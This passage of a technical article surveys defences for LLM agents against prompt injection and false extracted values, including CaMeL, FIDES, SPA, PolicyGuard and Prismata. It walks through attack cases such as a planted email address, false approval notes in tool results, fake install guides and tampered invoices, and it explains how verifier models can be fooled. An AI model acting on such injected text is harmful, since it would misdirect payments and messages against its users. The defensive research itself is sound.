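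These studies used models from 2025 or early 2026 and did not test slot filling, so their exact percentages may not carry over. They also replayed attacks that had worked on one model, but an attacker who knows about both extractors can look for a text that fools both.

Testing each extractor separately will not reveal this risk. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that when an attacker tailors a different text to each safeguard, the safeguards are no longer tested on the same input. If two extractors each fail 10% of the time on different sets of emails, those rates do not determine how often one email defeats both.

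### Shared mistakes on honest text

Models also make the same mistakes when there is no attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make a second opinion more independent.

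The choice of second model still matters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Different models failed more independently than repeated runs of one model, while changing the prompting strategy made a negligible difference. Even so, majority voting achieved less than half the gain expected if failures were independent.

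Refusing to answer when models disagree is much safer than taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Accepting only unanimous answers would therefore have let through a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, though it would also have meant refusing every question on which any model disagreed.

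### AWS's three translations

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks apply this stricter rule to translations from text into logic. In the version that An and colleagues tested, three models independently translate a question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so two formulas can match even if they are written differently. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the same claim.

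In one of their examples, a visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season. A chatbot answers no. If all three models translate this answer as "entry is not allowed", the confidence is 3/3. If one of them writes "entry is allowed", the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3, and under the default threshold of 3/3 the service reports the translation as ambiguous. According to AWS, the report includes up to two competing interpretations and scenarios that show how they differ, and customers can lower the threshold to get more definite results at a higher risk of error.

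The example also shows that a second model can be a poor check. The chatbot was wrong, because the visitor could buy discounted credits and get in for about $35.34. An and colleagues asked two Claude models to judge the answer, and both approved it after wrongly concluding that credits would not help, whereas the solver found the cheaper combination.

To measure the effect of redundancy, they compared three settings on the 563 question-and-answer pairs described earlier. They had built these from 391 human-annotated questions about 59 documents, which form part of a dataset called ConditionalQA. Of the pairs, 377 were valid and 186 were not, and each ran three times:

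| Translations that must agree | Wrong approvals, of 558 | Correct approvals, of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, no comparison | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Two of three | 14 (2.5%) | 191 (16.9%) |
| All three | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |

Requiring all three translators to agree removed almost two-thirds of the wrong approvals and almost half of the correct ones. If three equally accurate translators had failed independently, a 4.8% error rate would have fallen to about 0.01%, or less than one wrong approval in 558. Shared translation errors may explain part of the difference. Another possible cause is an error in the policy, which a model had also translated and nobody had corrected for this test. Such an error would affect all three translations equally.

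In a further test, a model revised each rejected answer up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. The test included 14 questions whose answers were not in the source documents, so no answer to them deserved approval. AWS's checker eventually approved an answer to one of these questions, a panel of three model judges to nine, and a single model judge to all 14. No attacker took part, but anyone who can resubmit a request after reading why it was refused has a similar advantage.

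### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) repeated the figure in its title. Neither announcement named a test set.

The closest published result is the 99.4% soundness described earlier, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The service approved only 14.9% of correct answers, which is the measure a reader might take "detecting correct responses" to mean. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. These two figures are low because the service is designed to favor refusing, which suits a guardrail, but "99% accuracy" is a misleading description of the results.

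None of these figures measures resistance to an attacker, as AWS's warning about prompt injection implies. Comparing translations also would not expose the employee who falsely claimed 18 months of service, because three good translators would all produce 18, with a confidence of 3/3.

### A grammar in place of a second model

A checker can avoid the correlated errors of language models by not using one for the comparison. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches unstable translations, but it can miss an error in the first formula because the later steps work from that formula.

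Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, derive the comparison from a grammar. Their system takes an English sentence and a model's translation of it into logic, then works as follows:

1. The English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, lists the possible structures of the sentence.
2. Fixed code turns each structure it supports into a logical formula.
3. A solver compares the model's formula with each of these by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false.
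4. If no such situation exists for at least one reading, the system certifies the translation. If it has searched every supported reading and none matches, it rejects the translation. Otherwise it abstains.

The system has to compare a translation against several readings because sentences can be ambiguous. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one, and the system accepts either translation.

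Clark and Katz built a test set, LongFaithCheck, from 2,000 long sentences with translations. Half of the translations were correct, and each of the others had one deliberate error, such as a missing negation. The model judges were small open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

| Checker | Correct translations accepted | Wrong translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
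| Best single model judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three model judges | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Round trip, majority of three models | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The majority vote was worse at catching errors than the best judge, as in the Colombian law test. FOL-Proof agreed with the reference on 99.7% of 3,000 translations that models had produced. All ten disagreements were wrong acceptances caused by ambiguity. In five of them, it accepted a reading that the grammar allows but few speakers intend, such as taking "some parcel is not damaged" to mean that no parcel is damaged. An attacker who chooses the wording might be able to exploit this.

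The system also abstains often, which limits its use. When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a question only if every sentence involved had a certified translation, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in three standard test sets. The system's rules cover a controlled part of English, so it would probably abstain on many customers' emails.

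Clark and Katz call LongFaithCheck "adversarial", but its difficulty comes from long sentences and small changes to the formulas, not from injected text. The design should resist injected instructions well, since a grammar parses an instruction like any other sentence and cannot carry it out. But a false statement about a return parses as easily as a true one, so parsing alone would not catch it.

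### The same email or another source

In the earlier notation, E(x) is the extractor's output, t is what a careful person would take from the email, and w is the truth. A verifier that reads only the email can test whether E(x) = t but not whether t = w, because the email does not settle what is true. If the email contains a false statement, the verifier can at most confirm that the extractor copied it faithfully, as Habib and colleagues' verifier did with permissions that an attacker had added to a policy document.

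| Cause of the false value | Second extractor | Grammar-based verifier | Shop's order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor misreads an honest email | Often catches it | Catches it if it can parse the text | Catch it |
| Injected instruction misleads the extractor | Catches it if the second model resists | Should catch it if it can parse the text | Catch it |
| Customer states a false purchase date | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it |
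| Customer gives another person's order number | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it if code compares the owner with the login |

The other source has to be independent of the customer. If the returns record is marked "returned" because the customer ticked a box on a web form, checking the email against it only compares two statements by the customer.

When a trustworthy record exists, code can read the value from it and ignore the extracted one. A verifier is more useful when a fact appears only in the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a change.

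### PolicyGuard and the missing attack tests

Verifiers are rarely tested against an attacker. Dantas and colleagues note that the components that verify an agent's actions are themselves targets, and describe adversarial evaluation of the whole pipeline as "systematically absent". Their review may have missed some work, since a repeat of their search found ten eligible studies that the first had overlooked. But the published results for AWS's checks and FOL-Proof are consistent with their finding.

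*PolicyGuard* places a second model between a customer-service agent and its tools. Before any call that would change a record, this verifier reads the conversation and the company's policy, marks each requirement as met or not met, and passes or blocks the call. It is instructed to rely only on values confirmed by tool results, not on the user's claims.

The researchers tested it on 24 airline tasks in which the correct response was to refuse, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. In two of the three attacks, a simulated customer falsely claimed either that a supervisor had given approval or that the agent had already completed the required checks. In the third, the researchers inserted a false note of approval into the results of two lookup tools. A task counted as a success only if the agent handled it correctly in all four runs.

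| Attack | Successes, agent alone | Successes with PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| False claim of a supervisor's approval | 18 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| False claim of completed checks | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| False note in tool results | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

PolicyGuard helped in every case, but the sample is small and each attack used fixed wording that did not adapt to the verifier. In the third test, calls that change records reached the airline's system in 2 of 96 runs with the verifier and 11 of 96 without it. The researchers did not trace either of those two runs to the false note.

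The verifier is a model instructed to trust only tool results, and it did not always follow that instruction. In one run without an attack, the agent claimed that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. The verifier accepted the claim, and only the booking system's check stopped the payment. The researchers suggest having the verifier cite structured results or run its own read-only lookup.

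If the conversation were hidden from the verifier, the customer couldn't influence it, but the verifier also couldn't see what the customer had agreed to. When the researchers tried this with a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 runs of tasks that required a legitimate change.

The rule also treats a tool result as a single trusted source, although other people may have written parts of it. A shop's order system might return both a purchase date that the shop recorded and a delivery note that the customer typed. PolicyGuard's prompt doesn't distinguish between the two. PolicyGuard resisted the false note, but the researchers caution that it may not resist one worded differently.

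## Does tracking where each value came from close the gap?

The simplest way to keep false claims out of the slots is to stop extracting facts that the shop has already recorded. Where no record exists, a system can track where each value came from and restrict what untrusted values can be used for.

### Reading the facts from the shop's records

Suppose the refund assistant knows who the customer is, either from a login or because the mail server has authenticated the sender's address. The extractor now fills only two slots, the order number and the amount, and code does the rest:

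```
order = the logged-in customer's order with this number

allow the refund if
    order exists
    and amount ≤ order.price − order.refunded
    and amount ≤ 200
    and order.days ≤ 30
    and order.returned = true
```

The email that falsely claimed 12 days and a completed return now fails, because the database shows 74 days and no return. If an email leads the extractor to combine the lamp's $180 price with the cable's order number, that fails too, because the customer paid only $15 for the cable.

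In the earlier notation, a is the arguments and r(a) is the recorded facts about the order that a names. The code guarantees that P(a, r(a)) is true. An attacker who fully controls the extractor can choose a, but a must name one of the customer's own orders, and that order determines r(a).

This guarantee depends on the records being accurate and up to date. A warehouse worker can scan the wrong parcel or accept an empty box. Two emails that arrive together could both pass before either refund is recorded, so the shop has to check the balance and record the refund in one step. The extractor can still pick the wrong one of the customer's own orders, though the shop will refund that order only if it is eligible.

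A programming language can force an agent to use a record. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) describe an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The agent writes short programs in Haskell. The function that adds an entry accepts only values of a type called Trusted, and only the function that fetches a record from DBLP can create one. If the agent's program tries to add an entry that the model made up, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. The model can still choose the wrong paper, much as the extractor can choose the wrong order.

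### CaMeL and one planted address

Many tasks have no such record. A user may want to write to someone whose address appears only in a chat message. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a design for these cases. It extends the dual-LLM pattern by attaching provenance to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it works in five steps:

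1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a value from a text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a set type.
4. The interpreter attaches *capabilities* to each value, which record its sources and who may read it.
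5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary Python examines the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send Bob a message, with his address to be found in a chat channel. In simplified form, the plan is:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(to = address, body = "Meeting at 3pm")
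```

Suppose an attacker has posted in the channel that Bob has a new address, which the attacker controls. The post can't add a step to the plan, because the plan existed before the interpreter opened the channel. But the quarantined model may well return the attacker's address, and the type check accepts it because it is well-formed. The interpreter then stores the address with the channel as its source. The messaging tool's policy determines what happens next.

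| Address | Policy accepts only addresses from the user | Policy also accepts addresses from the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Allow | Allow |
| Bob's real address, posted in the channel | Deny | Allow |
| Attacker's address, posted in the channel | Deny | Allow |

The second and third rows are identical because the two addresses have the same provenance. The strict policy stops the attack but also stops the user from reaching Bob. A company whose staff routinely share addresses in the channel might reasonably choose the looser policy, which would let the planted address through even with its origin recorded accurately. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) correctly describes CaMeL as preventing "unauthorized data flows" even if an attacker alters a recipient's address, but the looser policy authorises the flow to the planted address.

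CaMeLoT, the extension Nikolaou and colleagues built, can reject this plan before any tool runs, because the plan shows that an address from the quarantined model will reach the messaging tool. It then describes the violation to the privileged model, which can try to repair the plan.

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. It hides attacks in the data that the tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". The claim about task performance is generous, because Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss of completed tasks from such defences at up to 30%.

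Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49 (51%). Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked another 17. In 22 more, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, a failure that a stronger model might fix. The other nine succeeded only with CaMeLoT, mostly because CaMeL's policies also check facts available only at run time, such as who can read a file.

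### Integrity labels in FIDES

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system, which ranks slots by how much information they can carry, also gives every value two security labels. The *integrity* label is trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from an untrusted value is untrusted. The *confidentiality* label lists who may read the value. If a text combines two documents, only people who may read both may read it.

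The planner's *context*, everything its model has read so far, also has labels. If the model read an untrusted email, its context would become untrusted, and the policy would block consequential actions from then on. FIDES therefore hides such an email in a variable, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The model can open the variable if it has to, but the policy will then block those actions.

A policy can set different requirements for each argument of a call. For a message, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body, so an agent may send a colleague a summary of three emails from strangers. Costa and colleagues point out that one of the emails could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The call would still pass unless the policy also required a trusted body.

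Their formal model allows finer labels that list everyone who could have written a value. This would help with Bob's address if the chat service reliably recorded who posted each message. When a model reads the whole channel, the extracted address could have come from anyone in it, so the label lists them all. But if code first selects the messages that Bob posted, the label lists only Bob, and a policy can accept his address and reject one that someone else planted. An attacker would then need access to Bob's account to plant an address that the policy accepts.

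The tests used the simpler labels, with GPT-4o as the model. "Policies" in the table means the system blocked any call that broke a policy. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
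| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies reduced successful attacks to zero, and hiding text in variables recovered much of the lost usefulness in every task category except travel. Some of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

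The zero for FIDES with policies excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's scoring counted as successful. Costa and colleagues removed them after inspection, discounting cases in which a policy had blocked the action, cases in which the policy permitted it, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. That is fair for a test of whether attackers can redirect an agent, but changed text is what corrupts a slot, so the zero doesn't mean that every extracted value was correct.

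### SPA and values that persist

SPA, the defence by Girrens and Wang, extends this approach to agents that remember things between requests. For each request, the planner's model writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Code works out every value's label from the plan and rejects the plan if an insufficiently trusted value would reach a tool. The model doesn't get a second attempt, so it can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. An interpreter carries out an accepted plan exactly as written.

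SPA stores each result with its label. It bases later plans on a description of the result, such as "details of the Acme invoice", and never on its contents. In the invoice example, Tuesday's plan retrieves the attacker's account number along with the untrusted label it received on Monday. If the payment tool requires trusted arguments, SPA rejects the plan before the payment goes through.

SPA also labels decisions, which matters for claims like the return status. Consider this plan:

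```
if returned (extracted from the email):
    refund(order = 5512, amount = 180)
```

The refund's order number and amount could both come from a trusted source, so a tracker that followed only arguments would not flag it. In SPA, every step inside a branch takes on the label of the branch's condition. The condition for this refund depends on an untrusted claim, so the refund is labeled untrusted, and the plan fails if the refund tool requires trusted input.

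Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version that spreads each task over several requests.

| Test | Measure | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed, no attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Attack success | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Several requests | Tasks completed, no attack | 62.5% | 35.3% |

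In the first test, the label checks removed four successful attacks out of 949 and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Planning before reading any data had already stopped almost all the attacks, which mainly try to redirect the agent, so there were few left for the checks to stop. Girrens and Wang say that the attack is only a weak test of the danger from stored values that become harmful later. In the second test, AgentDojo counted two of the remaining successes even though SPA had rejected the plan in those runs.

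Part of the drawback comes from giving each SPA tool a single trust requirement for all its arguments. One untrusted argument therefore blocks the call, even if it is only the body of a message. Girrens and Wang suggest a separate requirement for each argument, as in FIDES.

### When the model resists every attack

AgentDojo's fixed attacks have become too weak to show what tracking adds. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. All four models resisted all 105 attacks, even with the policies switched off.

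The researchers therefore simulated the worst case for ELBA. Whenever a part of the agent read injected text, they replaced that part's instructions with the text, as if the model had followed it fully. Between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%. This is better evidence for tracking than a low rate of successful attacks on a resistant model, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the injected text.

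ELBA also completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. An agent in ELBA can read data and then decide what to do next, with fewer permissions if the data was untrusted, whereas CaMeL's planner has to set its plan in advance. Tracking therefore lowers task completion partly because of the system design around the labels.

### Who assigns the labels?

All these guarantees assume correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but an operator has no list of future attacks to label from. If a shop marks its whole order record as trusted, any delivery note the customer typed is trusted too. Girrens and Wang count the labels and policies as part of the trusted computing base.

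Labels can also depend on facts that are unknown when the plan is made. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar entry's description, which is trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if someone else did. CaMeLoT treats every uncertain value as untrusted, which is safe but can block harmless plans.

On the open web, nobody has labelled the pages. A shopping page mixes the shop's own buttons with reviews and advertisements from other people, and an agent's action may be no more informative than "click element 101". If a language model assigns the labels, an attacker can try to mislead that model, so the guardrail still depends on a model to supply its inputs correctly.

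Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, accept that the labelling model will sometimes be wrong and limit how far an error can spread. A web page is a tree of nested elements, so every button has a path that leads to it from the top of the page. Prismata judges each button in two ways:

- The *action gate* is a model that sees only the user's task and the path to that button. It decides whether the task needs the button. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision, because the model never reads it.
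- The *Biba parser*, named after a 1977 model of data integrity, moves down the path one level at a time. A model labels each level before it sees what is inside. Once it has labelled a section as customer reviews, perhaps because of the heading, everything in that section has at most the permissions of a review.

Ordinary code then gives each element e the lower of the two permissions:

permission(e) = min(gate(e), parser(e))

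An attacker has to mislead both models to raise a button's permissions. The injected text must lie on the path to the button, with nothing above it to show that other people's content follows. Even then, the error affects only elements whose paths contain the injected text.

Villa and colleagues measured how often this happens on 5,664 real pages with 90,408 pieces of content from users, sellers or advertisers. Of these, 1,086 lay on a path to something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those (0.10% of the total) had no warning above them. Most of the 94 led to ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site, leaving 15 cases (0.017% of the total). Language models did the annotation, so the survey may miss some of the same things as the models that Prismata relies on.

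They then tested Prismata on simulated websites against three kinds of malicious pop-up, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent.

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Cost of model use, 20 tasks | $1.11 | $1.62 |
| Total duration of model requests, 20 tasks | 1,650 s | 4,128 s |

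Prismata reduces task completion much less than FIDES or SPA does, although it was tested on different tasks, most of which the agent failed even without it. Its main drawback is extra computation. Many of the requests run in parallel, so users may not wait two and a half times as long. The dollar figures apply only if Prismata reuses labels for page structures it has seen before, which Villa and colleagues consider essential to keeping it cheap.

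The structure limits what an attacker can do to the labels, but the models also make mistakes even without an attack. Villa and colleagues compared the labels from six models with those of a human expert on 20 pages. For every model, more than 93% of the elements that its labels left available were also available under the expert's labels. A single error among the remaining elements could still expose an important button.

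Prismata also doesn't judge whether permitted content is true. If a user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read the reviews, and a fake review can lead it to pick the wrong product. Villa and colleagues leave that judgement to the websites' moderators and the model.

### Tasks that need values from untrusted text

The main objection to origin tracking is that people use agents to act on what strangers send them. An agent can't pay a bill, for example, if it isn't allowed to use the amount written on it. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks require the agent to see some data before it can choose its next action. Many of the failures in banking were intended, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that the policies classed as untrusted.

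Sometimes the user's request is the weak point. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide online and follow it. If the agent finds a fake guide, it installs the attacker's software while doing what the user asked. Their system, PFI, isolates untrusted text and intervenes when data from it would reach a sensitive tool. On AgentDojo, PFI raised the share of tasks that agents completed securely from 28% to 56%, averaged over several models. No attack succeeded, but the agents still failed more than 40% of the tasks.

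One way to address the objection is to have the system ask the user. According to TechSpot, CaMeL's interpreter can request confirmation instead of blocking an action. Kolluri and colleagues built a version of FIDES called Prudentia that is designed to ask less often. Its planner is given the policies and can ask the user for *approval*, which covers one action, or *endorsement*, which marks a piece of data as trusted from then on. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

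With the model o3-mini, an agent that sought approval for every consequential action completed 24% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking the user any questions, while FIDES completed 50% and Prudentia 59%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 interventions over the whole benchmark and FIDES needed 37, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). No people took part in these tests, so the researchers counted the calls that would have required a question and assumed that the user would approve them whenever the task succeeded.

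Asking the user fewer questions should help, since people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading, as the simulated reviewers described earlier did. But each endorsement then covers more, so a user who endorses the to-do list after a quick look also endorses an eleventh item that an attacker added, and the policy won't stop the agent from acting on it. Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker might also manipulate the information shown in the prompt, and they leave the design of a safer prompt to future work.

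A question is useful only if the person answering it can know the answer. An employee can recognise a colleague's address but probably not a supplier's account number. If the refund assistant asked the customer to confirm the return, it would get the same false claim again, so it has to ask the warehouse.

The other reply is to write down in advance when an untrusted value is acceptable. Girrens and Wang propose that a system should raise a value's trust label only after an explicit check. For an assistant that pays suppliers' invoices, the rules might be:

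| Slot from the invoice | When the code accepts it |
|---|---|
| Note to the accounts department | Always, since no rule or payment uses it |
| Purchase order number | If the order is open and belongs to this supplier |
| Amount | If it is no more than the unpaid part of that order |
| Account number | If it matches the supplier's account on file |

Each rule allows an untrusted value to be used for one purpose. The planted account number fails the last check, and an honest invoice passes all four, so the company can pay its bills without trusting invoices in general. Three of the rules rely on a record that the supplier can't edit, so the design again depends on the order database. The code could instead pay the account on file. The number on the invoice would then be useful mainly as a warning, because a mismatch means either that the supplier has changed banks or that someone has tampered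 with the invoice.

A new supplier has no account number on file, and no label or rule can provide one. An employee has to confirm the number with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.
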